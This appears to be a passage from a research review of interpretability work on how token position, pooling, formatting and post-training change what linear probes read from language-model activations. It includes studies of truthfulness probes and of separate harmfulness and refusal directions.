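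Last-token probes can also do very well. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token of each text in three models, with AUROCs of 0.957 to 0.983. Applying the same directions at every token and taking the maximum score reduced the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. Averaging the activations and refitting the directions to the averages gave slightly worse results for truthfulness, but not for the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, which is spread over the whole text.

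The loss from maximum pooling might arise because the last-token direction may not track truthfulness at earlier tokens, or because a maximum picks out the most extreme reading. Sadeghi and Becker point out that a direction fitted to all the tokens might have done better. Measuring the AUROC at each token separately would help distinguish these explanations.

A probe's output can also be meaningless if it is read too early in a sentence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) shows probes making confident predictions at words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence contains a claim. It recommends training probes to learn which tokens to use instead of always reading the last one. Incomplete text isn't always a serious problem, though. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector of false answers on questions with complete answers and tested it on partial ones. Its AUROC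 was only 4.9 percentage points lower with the first 5% of the answer than with the full answer, perhaps because the question alone indicated how likely the model was to make a mistake.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, train probes to predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will solve a maths or coding problem. They use cross-validation to choose the layer, the regularization strength and the token position, which is one of the last few tokens of the prompt. Tuning the position is sensible, but the chosen position needs to be reported with the result. The same choice can also refer to different tokens in different models, since the last token of the prompt is a line break in Qwen2.5 and the word "assistant" in GPT-OSS.

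At some tokens, a probe can do worse than chance on nouns it wasn't trained on. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) trained probes to read the roles of nouns in a sentence, using pairs such as doctor and nurse or teacher and student, and tested them on a new pair, driver and passenger. At the noun itself, probes on the full residual stream did better than chance. At the end of the sentence, their accuracy was 28.3%, where chance is 50%. Because they reversed the roles more often than not, moving the threshold wouldn't have made them useful. The roles were still encoded at the end of the sentence, since probes could read them there for the pairs they had trained on. The probes had probably learned something specific to each pair, such as "the doctor is the one acting", as the tensor product account of fillers and roles would predict.

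*Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes trained on base models to the same models after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the models had to judge a text's authorship, the old probes still worked at the tokens of the text but did worse at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. In the upper third of the network, the separation between the two classes at that last token fell by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 standard deviations. New probes trained on the post-trained models could still read the information there, although in four of the six model families they did so less well on at least one set of texts. Some of the information had therefore moved to other directions, and some had become harder to read.

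### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

The choice of token can also determine which property a probe learns. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two might represent harmfulness or the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found representations of both, at different tokens.

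They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens. They chose these positions because removing the formatting tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

At each position, Zhao and colleagues located one cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then looked at harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused. At the end of the instruction, these lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's response. Of the neighbouring tokens tested, only the last token of the instruction grouped requests by harmfulness in every model.

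As the researchers note, the clusters don't rule out that the end of the prompt also represents harmfulness, but incorrectly in these cases, which would explain the model's wrong decisions. To test this, they added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful and refusing it therefore called for opposite replies. Steering a harmless request along the direction from the end of the instruction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

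This is good evidence that the directions have different effects. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1. Without the added question, steering along either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not have distinguished them.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and labels it "harmfulness". If the probe then fails on a jailbreak that the model accepts, its direction represented refusal all along, and the training examples didn't separate refusal from harmfulness. A classifier based on the harmfulness clusters identified 75% of persuasion attacks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model.

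These results don't show what either direction represents at the other's position. A test would be to use both directions at both tokens, on harmful requests the model accepts and harmless requests it refuses. *HARC* (2026) has since proposed a training method that ties the two directions together in both prompts and responses.

### Frozen probes and numbered sentences

A change in formatting alone can stop a probe from working. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 networks a list of nine numbered sentences and added a random vector to the activations of one sentence. They then used a probe to try to identify that sentence from a token just after the list.

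In three untrained networks with random weights, frozen probes were right 20.6–28.9% of the time on new numbered sentences. Without the numbering, accuracy on the same sentences fell to 11.1–12.2%, close to the chance level of 11.1% (one in nine). These figures don't describe trained language models, and the experiment added vectors eight times as long as a typical activation.

Removing the labels also shortens the text, which changes every token's position and its distance from the probe. Rubin and colleagues therefore don't attribute the loss to the numbering alone, and they note that the information may still be there. Replacing the labels with the same number of neutral tokens would keep the positions fixed. Training a new probe on the unnumbered lists would show whether the altered sentence was still identifiable. Since these networks had never learned what a number means, changes in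 how the added vector spreads through the network explain the loss better than a change in the meaning of a learned feature.

### What to state about a probe

Researchers who make a claim about a probe should state which tokens it reads and how they chose them. "The last token" is ambiguous if formatting tokens follow the user's text. Researchers should also report the range of lengths in each dataset used to train the probe, set its threshold and test it, since these ranges can differ. They should also describe the pooling rule and any change to it between training and use.

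Probes also need to be tested across contexts. A truth probe tested on single questions may fail late in a conversation, as one did on Gemma when the model began expressing the beliefs of a spiritual teacher. The most useful tests hold out one kind of change at a time, such as greater length, more turns or a different format. For each change, researchers should report missed cases, false alarms, the AUROC at each position, and the accuracy with both the original threshold and a new one, keeping the probe's weights frozen. If the AUROC has dropped, they should also try another pooling rule and a newly trained probe. Researchers who compare layers should report the same results, because a probe's readings can also shift or change scale between layers.

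Finally, a probe should be compared with a baseline that uses only position. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained probes to detect whether a video model had already received the evidence it needed to answer a question. When all the negative examples came from before the evidence appeared, elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.950, so a probe could have scored that well by tracking only time. Taking negative examples from both before and after the evidence reduced the AUROC for elapsed time to 0.527, while the probes still worked in all seven models tested.
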